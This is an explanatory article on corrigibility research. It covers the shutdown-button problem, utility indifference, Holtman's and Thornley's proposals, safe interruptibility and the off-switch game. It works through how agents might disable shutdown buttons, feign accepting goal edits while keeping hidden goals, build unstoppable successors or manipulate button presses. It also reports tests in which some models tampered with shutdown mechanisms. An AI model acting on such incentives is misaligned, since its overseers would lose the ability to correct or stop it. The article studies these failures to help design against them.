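# Types of Corrigibility in AI Agents, and Whether Myopia Yields Corrigibility

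## Corrigibility and why goal-directed agents resist correction

An AI agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its operators' attempts to correct it, shut it down or change its goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term. Researchers have since applied it to agents that accept correction for quite different reasons. Some have also argued that myopia would easily supply such a reason, because an agent that cares only about the near future has little to gain by guarding against a correction whose effects come later.

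The problem hardly arises with ordinary software, because someone who finds a bug can stop the program and edit it. Soares and colleagues expect it only once a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of using it, or building new agents that lack it.

### Goals as numbers

Here, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes. Decision theorists describe its goal with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows what will result from an action, it compares actions by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to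 take an umbrella on a walk when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker takes the umbrella.

Utility here measures only preference. An agent that maximises it need not be selfish or feel anything. When researchers write that an AI agent "wants" one outcome more than another, they usually mean that the first outcome has higher utility for the agent.

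In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers it receives from its environment after each action. The agent tries to maximise the expected total of these rewards. If the interaction has no natural end, that total could be infinite, so the agent multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, and maximises R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. A reward of 10 delayed by three steps counts for 7.29 at γ = 0.9 and 1.25 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, calls such an agent "myopic".

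### The 2015 definition

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tell the programmers that they have broken. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system as it changes, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

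That last requirement covers every successor, meaning any agent that the original agent builds, launches or turns itself into. Without it, an agent could obey every shutdown command and still leave a copy running on another machine.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) models the problem mathematically with a single shutdown button. The agent's utility function should make it shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. The agent should build successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its base goal, meaning whatever it pursues when nobody is correcting it. The button is a simplified model for reasoning about the problem, not a literal proposal for advanced systems. An agent that did nothing would satisfy every requirement except pursuing the base goal, so the difficulty is satisfying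 the others with an agent that is still useful.

### Where the incentive to resist comes from

Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a task. Finishing is worth 10, being shut down before the end is worth 0, and disabling the shutdown button carries a penalty of 1. Let p be the probability that someone presses the button. The agent's expected utility is 10 × (1 − p) if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it. At p = 5%, leaving the button alone yields 9.5, so the agent does that, but at p = 25% it would yield only 7.5, so the agent disables the button. The threshold is p = 10%, which is the penalty divided by the value of finishing. If finishing were worth 1,000, the threshold would be 0.1%.

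Nothing in this sum mentions survival. The agent disables the button for the reason the walker takes the umbrella.

Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the agent's utility for shutdown is low enough, it will choose an action that is worse than the default by its base goal but makes a button press less likely. In the example, with p at 25%, this happens when the shutdown utility is below 6. Raising that utility above 10 creates the opposite incentive, and an agent that could not reach its own button might do something alarming so that its programmers would press it. The less the manipulation sets back the base goal, the closer the shutdown utility must be to 10, so later proposals add a correction term to keep the two outcomes equal in utility.

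Another obvious remedy is to penalize the agent for disabling the button. If the penalty raises the utility lost by doing so from 1 to 8, the agent tolerates any risk of a press up to 80%. But the penalty applies only to the acts its designers thought to describe. The agent still benefits from any other route to the same end, so it has every reason to look for one. Soares and colleagues think it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if its designers expect the search to fail. They compare it to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread.

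Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the 2015 result to a class of decision problems in which the agent's options include shutting down and permanently rewiring its own reward. It proves that no single reward function meets all five of the button criteria across that class if the agent maximises the function's discounted sum. The theorem assumes a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not cover an agent that discounts the future completely.

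Delay matters when an agent discounts future rewards. In the example, the agent gives up 1 now for a benefit of 10 that may come later. If the benefit would arrive three steps after the sacrifice, a discount factor of 0.9 raises the break-even probability from 10% to about 14%, and a factor of 0.5 raises it to 80%. With a factor of 0, the agent never makes the sacrifice. In the abstract of an earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley states that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button.

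The argument also assumes, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) states, that the agent treats its goal as settled and models human intervention as outside interference with no corrective value. Without this assumption, the incentive can reverse. In the off-switch game, as summarized in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an agent accepts shutdown because the agent is trying to serve a human's utility and is unsure what that utility is. Whether trained systems fit the assumption is an empirical question. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites tests in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task.

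### Changing the goal

Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction". Operators will more often want to edit an agent's goal and let it carry on, but the agent has the same reason to resist. *Corrigibility*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes a stamp-collecting agent whose operators want to make it collect bottle caps instead. The edit would lead to a future with fewer stamps, and the agent judges that future by its current goal of collecting stamps. If it values the future with stamps at 10 and the one with bottle caps at 0, and blocking the edit lowers the total by 1, then it again does better by blocking whenever the edit would otherwise have more than a 10% chance of going through.

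An agent can understand what its operators meant and still resist correction. If it maximises a function U, it may know that its programmers intended a different function, U\*, but it will still rate a switch to U\* poorly because it uses U to evaluate the switch.

An agent would probably resist an edit differently from a shutdown button. It can use force to protect itself from a button or tamper with the wiring, but the easiest way to resist an edit may be to let the operators think they have succeeded. Arbital describes an agent that does this while keeping its original goal as hidden functionality. Soares and colleagues describe one that pursues U\* until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, and then goes back to U. An edit may even be worse than shutdown from the agent's point of view. Shutdown only stops a stamp collector from collecting more stamps, but a capable agent edited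 to collect bottle caps might sell the stamps it already has.

### Tolerating and assisting

The phrase "tolerates or assists" covers two different demands, because an agent can tolerate correction without assisting it. Suppose the cable to the shutdown button comes loose one night while the agent is running. An agent that merely tolerates correction will not stop a technician from fixing the cable in the morning, but it will leave the cable loose until then, so the button will not work if something goes wrong overnight. An agent that assists correction reports the fault or plugs the cable back in.

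Under Arbital's primary specification, a corrigible agent tolerates correction. It has no preference or instrumental pressure to interfere when its operators try to modify, impede or halt it, and it does not deceive them or obscure its reasoning. It either has no inclination to build other agents or keeps the whole system corrigible when it does. Arbital assigns rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button to a stronger form of corrigibility, whereas Soares and colleagues include repairing it, or at least notifying the operators, among the basic requirements. An agent that neither repairs nor reports a broken shutdown button can therefore meet Arbital's primary specification without meeting Soares and colleagues' basic requirements.

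Arbital notes that operators might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown rather than actively helpful, but does not explain why. One possible reason is that an agent that wants corrections to happen has a motive to cause them, which the 2015 button conditions rule out. Helping also requires judgement. An agent that speeds up a correction because it believes its operators would want it if they knew what it knows is acting on its own theory of their interests, and that theory may itself need correcting. Passivity also has risks, however, because buttons can break and operators can miss problems.

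Other definitions require more than non-interference. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) take corrigibility to require that an agent follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, they also want the agent to help the human by keeping them informed enough to request shutdown when it would be beneficial.

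### A narrower demand

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks for much less. He sets aside deception, repair and successors, and starts from the three conditions in Thornley's statement of the problem: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He replaces the button with any shutdown request. He drops the ban on causing requests, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one. He also requires compliance only in specified circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary by situation.

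He then picks circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He picks these because people who doubt that AI poses an existential risk say that we could switch a malfunctioning system off. To answer them, he has to show that agents would resist shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic, not just that they sometimes resist it.

The example with the task and the button proves less than it seemed to when measured against that target. It gives the agent only one goal. If an agent has several goals, including respect for human preferences, staying switched on may serve one and damage another, and a catastrophe would set back many goals. The example also describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad compares this to his dog, who wants to eat something he has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request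 also gives the agent information. Suppose the agent values a catastrophe at −100, and an urgent request to shut down raises its estimate of the probability of one from 0 to 10%. Continuing is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and shutdown is still worth 0, so the agent stops.

This is a fair objection to any claim that all capable agents will resist shutdown no matter what. Thorstad adds that the stronger claim has a practical downside, because some methods for making agents accept shutdown reduce their performance, a loss he calls a safety tax. But the objection assumes an agent that already counts the catastrophe as bad. Soares and colleagues were considering agents whose programmers got the goal wrong, and a sufficiently wrong goal may give catastrophe no weight. For an agent like that, a request to shut down mainly raises p, which makes disabling the button more attractive. The narrower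 demand also leaves out ordinary faults that would never cause a catastrophe but that the operators would still like to fix.

### Three types of corrigibility

Corrigibility can be divided into three types according to why an agent meets these demands. In indifference corrigibility, the agent neither gains nor loses from correction by its own standards, so it has no reason to resist. In deference corrigibility, the agent accepts correction because it treats its operators' judgement as better than its own, or because obeying them is its highest priority. In cooperative corrigibility, the agent wants its operators to be able to correct it and helps them do so.

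While the button works, all three agents may look the same, since each stops when someone presses it. When the cable is loose, the indifferent agent has no reason to touch it, the deferential agent plugs it in if it thinks its operators want that, and the cooperative agent reports it without being asked.

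## Indifference to correction

In the example of the task and the button, indifference corrigibility would require giving shutdown exactly the same utility as finishing the task. But the utility of continuing changes with the agent's prospects, so no value that the designers fix in advance will stay correct. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique makes the agent calculate the value itself.

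### The correction term

Soares and colleagues analyse a version of the technique in a model where the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, then acts again. The agent has a normal utility function U_N, which expresses its base goal, and a shutdown utility function U_S, which scores how well it shuts down. Its utility is U_N if the programmers don't press the button and U_S + f(a) if they do, where f(a) is a correction term that depends on the agent's first action, a.

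The designers want the two branches to have the same expected value:

E[U_N | no press, a] = E[U_S | press, a] + f(a)

Moving one term across gives the correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Suppose continuing has utility 10 and shutdown has utility 2. The correction is then 10 − 2 = 8. Adding 10 replaces the utility the agent loses by stopping, and subtracting 2 cancels the utility it gets from shutdown. If p is the probability that the button is pressed, the agent's expected utility is (1 − p) × 10 + p × (2 + 8) = 10, whatever p is.

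The same cancellation happens with any numbers. If N is the expected value of the base goal when nobody presses the button, and S is the expected shutdown utility when somebody does, the total is (1 − p)N + p(S + N − S) = N. Since p and S cancel, the agent ranks its first actions by N alone. This is how an agent with only the base goal would rank them if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

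The agent still shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button. By then it has already taken its first action a, so the correction term f(a) is constant and adds the same amount to every remaining option. The agent therefore picks the option with the highest U_S.

The correction has to change with the value of continuing. If a windfall raises that value to 30, the correction must rise to 28, because a fixed 8 would leave shutdown worth only 10 and give the agent a reason to resist. If a setback lowers the value to 4, a fixed 8 would make shutdown the better outcome, and the agent would want somebody to press the button.

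### What an indifferent agent will not pay for

Suppose again that disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by 1. Without the correction, the agent would compare 10 − 8p for leaving the button alone with 9 for disabling it, and would disable it whenever p exceeded 12.5%. With the correction, the agent compares 10 with 9 even if a press is nearly certain, so it leaves the button alone.

Unfortunately, because the agent is indifferent to whether the button works, it is just as unwilling to give up any utility to help its operators. If the cable to the button has come loose and plugging it back in would lower the agent's utility from 10 to 9.99, the agent leaves it loose. It also won't warn the operators if writing the warning takes any time that it could spend on its task.

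Successors are a more serious case. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and must write the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose that making the software halt the machines on command takes slightly more effort, which lowers utility by 0.1, and that machines which keep running after a shutdown command score −1,000 on the shutdown utility function.

| Machinery | Value if nobody presses | Shutdown utility | Correction | Value if somebody presses |
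|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on command | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores commands | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent builds the machines that ignore commands. Any damage to the shutdown outcome increases the correction term by the same amount, so the damage doesn't lower the agent's utility. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will make this choice no matter how small the saving or how large the damage.

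Soares and colleagues consider this harder to fix than the technique's other faults, because this compensation is central to how the balancing works. An agent cannot behave exactly as if it were pursuing only its base goal before the shutdown button is pressed and also use resources to keep itself stoppable. Its designers also cannot simply tell it to preserve shutdown at all costs, since it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They say Armstrong's own version avoids the successor failure but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

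A more general difficulty is that successors are hard to separate from ordinary choices. Suppose the operators will almost certainly switch a stamp-collecting agent to collecting bottle caps next week. The agent can tie up its money in stamps now, or hire a buyer who will only ever buy stamps. Both choices have the same effect, but only the second creates another agent, so a rule about successors would miss the first.

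Suppose the collector could gain one extra stamp by wrecking every bottle-cap factory in the world. An agent that is indifferent in the sense of the formula gives bottle caps no weight until the switch, so it would take the stamp. A general preference for keeping its options open would not reliably stop it, since it could keep many options open that were all terrible for bottle caps. To refuse for the right reason, it must give bottle caps some weight before anyone has told it to collect them.

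### Managing the news

The formula also lets the agent gain by manipulating the button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean that the coin landed heads, so N would be 10. The correction would raise the pressed branch to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm to raise its expected utility from 5 to 10.

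The arm only changes which coin tosses the agent counts when it calculates the value of not being stopped; it has no effect on the coin. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that its programmers would press the button for it. It also has a reason to make people less likely to shut it down after an event that its flawed base goal rates very highly.

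This is consistent with the earlier result that the agent will not give up utility to change the probability of a press. That result assumes N is fixed, whereas the arm raises N by linking the press to bad luck. Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might do better to reason about what would happen if nobody pressed the button, rather than about what it can infer from the button not being pressed.

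### Holtman's attempted repair

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) claims that his design meets all five of the 2015 button criteria, subject to conditions on the agent's surroundings and on how its designers build it. He tests the design on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each petrol car adds 2 to the agent's utility and each electric car adds 1. At the end of the sixth step, people press a button to end petrol production, after which each petrol car subtracts 2. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

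Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the press even when one round of lobbying delays it by only a tenth of a step. Holtman's correction equals what the agent could have earned from the moment of the press onward under its normal rewards, minus what it can earn under its shutdown rewards. With this correction, the agent does not lobby in this basic version of the factory, even when one round would delay the press by five steps.

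Calculating forward from the press also avoids a problem with the 2015 formula, which uses the value of an action given that nobody presses the button. That value is undefined when the agent is certain that somebody will press the button, because the condition then has probability zero.

In the 2015 model, the agent's utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can damage it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent can lose or rewrite it. Holtman's main new result, which concerns successors, is a proof that the agent then has a reason to protect even the part of that function that governs shutdown.

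With the numbers from the derivation, the agent receives its actual shutdown reward plus 10 minus 2 after a press, where the 2 is what an agent with the original shutdown rewards would earn. If it has rewritten those rewards so that it shuts down badly and earns only 1, its total is 1 + 10 − 2 = 9. An unaltered agent gets 2 + 10 − 2 = 10, so the rewrite loses the agent 1.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *a shutdown problem proposal* argued that Holtman's agent will create successors that resist shutdown. He reasoned that until the shutdown button is pressed, the agent acts as if it will pursue its normal rewards forever, so it has no reason to keep the option of switching to the shutdown rewards. He suspected that the proof did not account for how the correction cancels those rewards. Another commenter replied that in the simulations, the full design chooses stoppable machines when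 it has the option.

Both seem to be partly right, because they have different successors in mind. If the agent rewrites itself, the cancellation is no longer exact, as the sum above shows, and Holtman's proof holds. If it builds a separate machine, the machine lowers the actual and subtracted shutdown rewards equally, so they cancel as they did in 2015. Holtman's own simulation supports this. The agent with only the correction is indifferent between adding a second petrol line that accepts a stop signal and adding one that does not, when both cost the same.

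That simulation may even be generous, since the second line stops only when the main agent sends it a signal. The compensation is based on an imagined future in which somebody has pressed the button but the agent carries on with its normal rewards. A line that read the button itself would also stop in that future, so it would be worth less to the agent than a line that ignored the button.

Holtman deals with separate machines by adding a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which the agent could no longer earn at least 5 under its shutdown rewards. With the penalty, the agent builds the stoppable line. It also gives up some production to preserve equipment it will need only after the button is pressed, which it would not do without the penalty. But the penalty covers only harms that the shutdown rewards measure. Those rewards count finished cars, so a line that makes only petrol engines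 can run forever without triggering the penalty.

For such cases, Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer helpers they can stop, because the agents' own plans may change. The agent could then stop its helpers, but the operators also need it to have a reason to do so after the shutdown button is pressed, and the shutdown rewards here don't provide one.

He reports several other limits himself:

- If disabling the button happens to raise production by 1% during that step, the agent is willing to disable it. The correction removes the incentive to prevent a press but not other reasons for interfering with the button, so Holtman wants designers to make interference expensive.
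- The agent no longer takes wild gambles on the coin, but if building the button-pressing arm is free and the odds are good, it will still gamble with the arm in place. Cost is again his remedy.
- A bribe of six petrol cars is enough to make the agent give up its correction. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its rewards raises the price to about 5,000 cars, but too large a penalty might lead it to build elaborate defences against meteorites, or make it easy to blackmail.
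- The agent may build a device that sabotages electric production only if it detects an agent running on pure shutdown rewards. The real agent never sets it off, but the imagined agent in the subtracted term does, so that term shrinks and the compensation grows. Holtman revises the correction to prevent this.

The sceptical commenter also complained that the design adds a patch for each failure, which he thought would leave it exposed to failures nobody had considered. The engine line supports him. Still, Holtman's correction improves on the 2015 formula, and his proof that an agent can have a reason to protect its own shutdown behaviour answers part of the successor problem. Designers still have to fix failures by adding the right incentives by hand.

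### Ignorance

Indifference is similar to ignorance, in which the agent plans as if correction could not happen. As the earlier algebra shows, an indifferent agent also chooses its first action as if nobody will press the button. But utility indifference changes what the agent values and leaves its predictions accurate, whereas ignorance changes the predictions it plans with.

Whether the agent builds the arm then depends on how it imagines the button staying unpressed. If it treats the unpressed button as evidence, it builds the arm. If it imagines that something holds the button up regardless of the coin or the arm, the chance of heads stays at one half, N stays at 5, and building the arm is a waste of effort. Soares and colleagues thought this second kind of reasoning might help.

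*A shutdown problem proposal* uses indifference to build an agent out of two parts, each with a veto over the other. One part pursues the base goal and plans as if nobody will press the button. The other pursues shutdown and plans as if somebody will. The shutdown part would veto a successor that cared only about the base goal. Both parts want an accurate reading of the button, since each expects the reading to favour it. The design guards against such successors and gives the agent a reason to improve the button's signal. But it does not protect the button from removal, because the shutdown part expects a press whether or not the button has been removed, and so has no reason to veto its removal.

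One commenter pointed out that an agent that plans on false assumptions would bet that the state of the button doesn't depend on whether a human presses it, and would lose money to anyone who knew better. Another worried that the shutdown part would veto investments whose returns arrive after it expects to stop. The reply was that this depends on how the designers write the shutdown part's goal. A third commenter thought that the two parts would have a motive to destroy each other to escape the veto.

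Holtman's agent incurs a similar loss even though its predictions are perfect, because it has to plan as if correction were not coming. In one run, it knows exactly when the button will be pressed, yet it gives up a step of production just beforehand to improve its petrol line, and never uses the improvement.

### Interruptibility

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's safe interruptibility is a form of indifference for agents that learn from experience. An operator who often interrupts an agent changes the experience it learns from, and the agent may learn to avoid the places where interruptions happen. A safely interruptible agent learns the same behavior it would have learned without interruptions.

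Some ordinary learning rules already tend to make agents indifferent to correction. Suppose a robot can earn a total reward of 7 by working indoors or 10 by carrying boxes in a yard, but an operator stops it in the yard half the time, leaving it with 0. Sarsa, a standard reinforcement-learning method, values a move by what the agent actually does next. It averages the stops into its estimate and values the yard at about 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning, another standard method, values a move by the best action available next. It learns that standing still in the yard is worth 0 and carrying boxes is worth 10, so it still values the yard at 10, and the robot keeps going out to where the operator can stop it.

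Safe interruptibility protects against a bias in learning, but indifference to correction requires more. The Q-learning robot has not counted the interruptions as a loss. If it also had a model of the world in which the operator's button caused lost boxes, it could plan to avoid being interrupted, like any other goal-directed agent. Safe interruptibility also gives the robot no reason to repair the button.

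### Missing preferences

Indifference has to be exact. If an agent is indifferent between two options and one gets slightly better, the agent will prefer that one. The correction term must therefore be recalculated after every unexpected gain or loss.

A missing preference is more stable than exact indifference. Someone who cannot decide between a career in law and one in music may still be unable to decide after the law firm adds £500 to its offer. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra £500 would have led them to choose law. They prefer the law job with the extra £500 to the same job without it, but have no preference between either law offer and music.

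Thornley presents his theorems about the shutdown problem partly as a guide to solving it. He proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything that happens up to shutdown. The agent prefers a productive long history to an unproductive one of the same length, but has no preference between a long history and a short one. Making the long history slightly more productive does not create a preference, so nobody has to keep a correction term up to date.

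An agent that lacks a preference between certain histories still needs a rule for choosing when it is unsure how long it will run. Suppose that a short history is worth 3 and a long one 10, and that disabling the button lowers the value of either by 1 but makes the long one more likely. An ordinary agent might accept that loss for a better chance of the long history. Thornley's agent can compare its options separately for each length. Disabling the button gives 2 instead of 3 if the history is short, and 9 instead of 10 if it is long. A rule against options that are worse at some length and better at none therefore forbids disabling the button.

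The same rule forbids the agent from giving up value to make a repair. Plugging in the loose cable slightly lowers value at every length, and its only other effect in this example is to make a short history more likely. In this respect the agent is no better than one with utility indifference. The rule also leaves some useful choices undecided because they are better at one length and worse at another. For example, an investment might lower the value of a short history from 3 to 2 and raise that of a long one from 10 to 15. The agent needs another way to make such choices that doesn't bring back a preference for longer histories.

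The standard objection to missing preferences is that others can exploit them. Suppose an agent starts with a long history worth 10. It has no preference between this and a short history worth 3, so it may agree to swap. It also has no preference between the short history and a long one worth 9, so it may swap again and end up with a worse long history than it started with. The usual reply is to have the agent remember the options it has given up and never accept anything worse than one of them. This blocks the second swap, but it makes the agent's choices depend on its past as well as its current options.

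### Indifference as a stop gradient

All these designs assume that somebody can specify how the agent values outcomes or makes choices. In modern machine learning, a training process adjusts a large network until it performs well, and nobody writes down the network's goal. To check such a system for indifference, an overseer would need to know what to look for inside it. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts on LessWrong as evhub, suggests an answer.

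He assumes that a competitive trained system will contain a goal, a model of the world, and a search for actions that the model predicts will serve the goal. An indifferent system, on his account, has a stop gradient in its world model. In machine learning, gradients show how changing each number in a network would change the result, and training uses them to adjust those numbers. At a stop gradient, the network uses a value, but no gradient passes back to the calculations that produced it. In an agent, a stop gradient would be a part of the world model that the search uses to predict but does not try to influence. The agent could predict that its operators will press the button tomorrow and plan accordingly, without considering plans for their effect on whether the operators press it.

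Utility indifference, the kind in the formula, lets the agent consider ways of changing the probability of a press but makes them worthless. A stop gradient instead keeps the search from optimizing through that probability at all. The stop gradient is also part of the system's internal workings, so evhub hopes that an overseer could verify it by inspection. Verifying it by testing behaviour alone would mean trying every possible input.

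He argues that agents with such a gap in their search may be common. Consider an agent that cares about the state of the world but not about the state of its own world model. An accurate model helps it plan, so it wants the model and the world to match. It could change either one to achieve this, but it has an incentive to change only the model. If a thermometer reading surprises it, it updates its estimate of the temperature rather than heating the room to make the old estimate correct. Its search therefore already tries to improve the match by changing the model, but not by changing the world.

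The example shows that one-way influence can arise naturally, but it is an easy case. The agent gains nothing by heating the room to make an old estimate correct, so there is no incentive that a stop gradient would need to block. Pressing the shutdown button does affect the agent's base goal, and a search that improved its plans in every other respect would have to leave this one route alone. Two commenters on the post had similar doubts. One thought indifference was fragile and rare among possible agents, though he allowed that he might be picturing unnatural cases, such as indifference to a stop button, and that the boundary between model and world might be more natural. The other tended to agree that indifference was rare.

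evhub's own main worry is about what the agent's search produces. An indifferent agent might search over policies, which are rules for choosing actions in different situations, and settle on one that is not indifferent. Suppose that it looks for the best program to run a warehouse. It may never consider the button itself, and still select a program that plans its own way around the button. The stop gradient constrains the first search, but the program that search finds may carry out another.

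He suggests giving the agent a further preference that every policy it produces should respect the same stop gradient, and having the overseer verify that the agent's searches enforce this. He calls this approach plausible. The agent would then no longer be indifferent to everything about correction, because it would care whether the policies it produces leave the button alone.

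## Deference and cooperation

Unlike an indifferent agent, deferring and cooperating agents care whether anybody corrects them. A deferring agent yields when its operators correct it. A cooperating agent also works to keep itself correctable, for example by explaining a plan that its operators seem to have misread.

### The off-switch game

One way to get deference is to make the agent unsure of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can take the action it is considering at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which has utility 0; or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press its off switch.

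Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected utility of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. If the human always judges correctly, waiting has an expected utility of 10p, because the human allows the action only if it is good. At p = 0.6, the robot expects 2 from acting, 0 from switching itself off and 6 from waiting. Even at p = 0.99, waiting is slightly better than acting, with an expected utility of 9.9 rather than 9.8.

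Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human presses the switch exactly when the action would do harm, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever the robot believes about the action's value. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It helps for the same reason any free information does, because the human's choice reveals whether the action is good before the robot commits to it.

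The result depends on the switch being more likely to be pressed when the action is bad. Suppose lightning hits the switch half the time, whatever the robot is planning. Waiting is then worth half of 20p − 10, which lies between the value of acting and the value of switching off, so it never beats the better of the two.

An uncertain robot even has a reason to repair a broken off switch. At p = 0.6, with a reliable human, a working switch raises the robot's expected utility from 2 to 6, so it would give up as much as 4 units of utility to repair the switch. At p = 0.95, the increase is only from 9 to 9.5.

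### Human error

People do misjudge plans. Let e be the probability that the human makes the wrong decision. A good action now goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

This is more than 20p − 10 when e < 1 − p, and more than 0 when e < p. If p is above one half, the robot would rather act than switch off, so it waits if and only if e < 1 − p.

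| p | Acting | Waiting, human never errs | Waiting, human errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate the robot tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |

The robot's chance of being wrong if it acts is 1 − p, so it defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would. Sometimes this is what people want. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation would lead the car to ignore an adult whom it wrongly believed to be confused.

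They also model a human who makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. The human lets an action of value U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable human. At β = 5, the human misjudges actions worth 1 or −1 about 45% of the time, actions worth 10 or −10 about 12% of the time, and actions worth 50 or −50 almost never. This pattern is optimistic for advanced systems, because the highest-stakes decisions may also be the hardest to judge.

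If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of permission rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choices track the value of the action, and this gain vanishes as the robot becomes certain of that value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

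Designers can make the robot defer by keeping it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this can lead it to worse choices. Suppose its evidence supports p = 0.95 but they make it behave as if p were 0.6, so that it waits for a human who errs 20% of the time. On the evidence, waiting is worth 10 × (0.95 − 0.2) = 7.5, while acting is worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in their model, and the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

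### Fully updated deference

The robot waits because the human knows something it does not, so it has less reason to wait as it learns. If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot stops waiting once p passes 0.9. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of the 2015 paper, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that has learned everything it can from people about its goal has no reason to let them overrule it.

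The agent may also prefer to learn about the goal in some way other than waiting for the human. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot could judge from the human's past choices whether the action is good, with an error rate of 1%. Deciding for itself would be worth 10(p − 0.01), while waiting for a human with a 10% error rate is worth 10(p − 0.1), so the robot would give up as much as 0.9 to disable the switch.

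If the robot's model of the human is right, people benefit because the robot makes fewer mistakes than they do. But operators want an off switch mainly in case the model is wrong. Ryan Carey, co-author of *Human Control*, has described cases in which an error in the agent's prior (its beliefs before it observes anything) removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Designers might give a robot gardener many hypotheses about how short its owner likes the grass, but none in which she cares about wild flowers. Every hypothesis favours mowing the meadow, so the robot is certain that mowing is right (p = 1) and will not wait for an owner who might make a mistake. If she shouts at it to stop, it concludes that she is mistaken. More shouting does not help, because no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

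The comments on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a 2025 post by Jeremy Gillen, discuss whether fully updated deference is a defect. One commenter argued that people cannot reasonably ask a rational agent to let them change their minds forever and never conclude that they are confused. The commenter also thought that a good Bayesian agent would notice its own errors. After about 30 bits of contrary evidence, or odds of a billion to one, it should suspect that the truth lies outside its hypotheses and look for new ones. Gillen replied that such an agent stops being corrigible after some number of updates, whereas the point of corrigibility is to survive the designers' mistakes.

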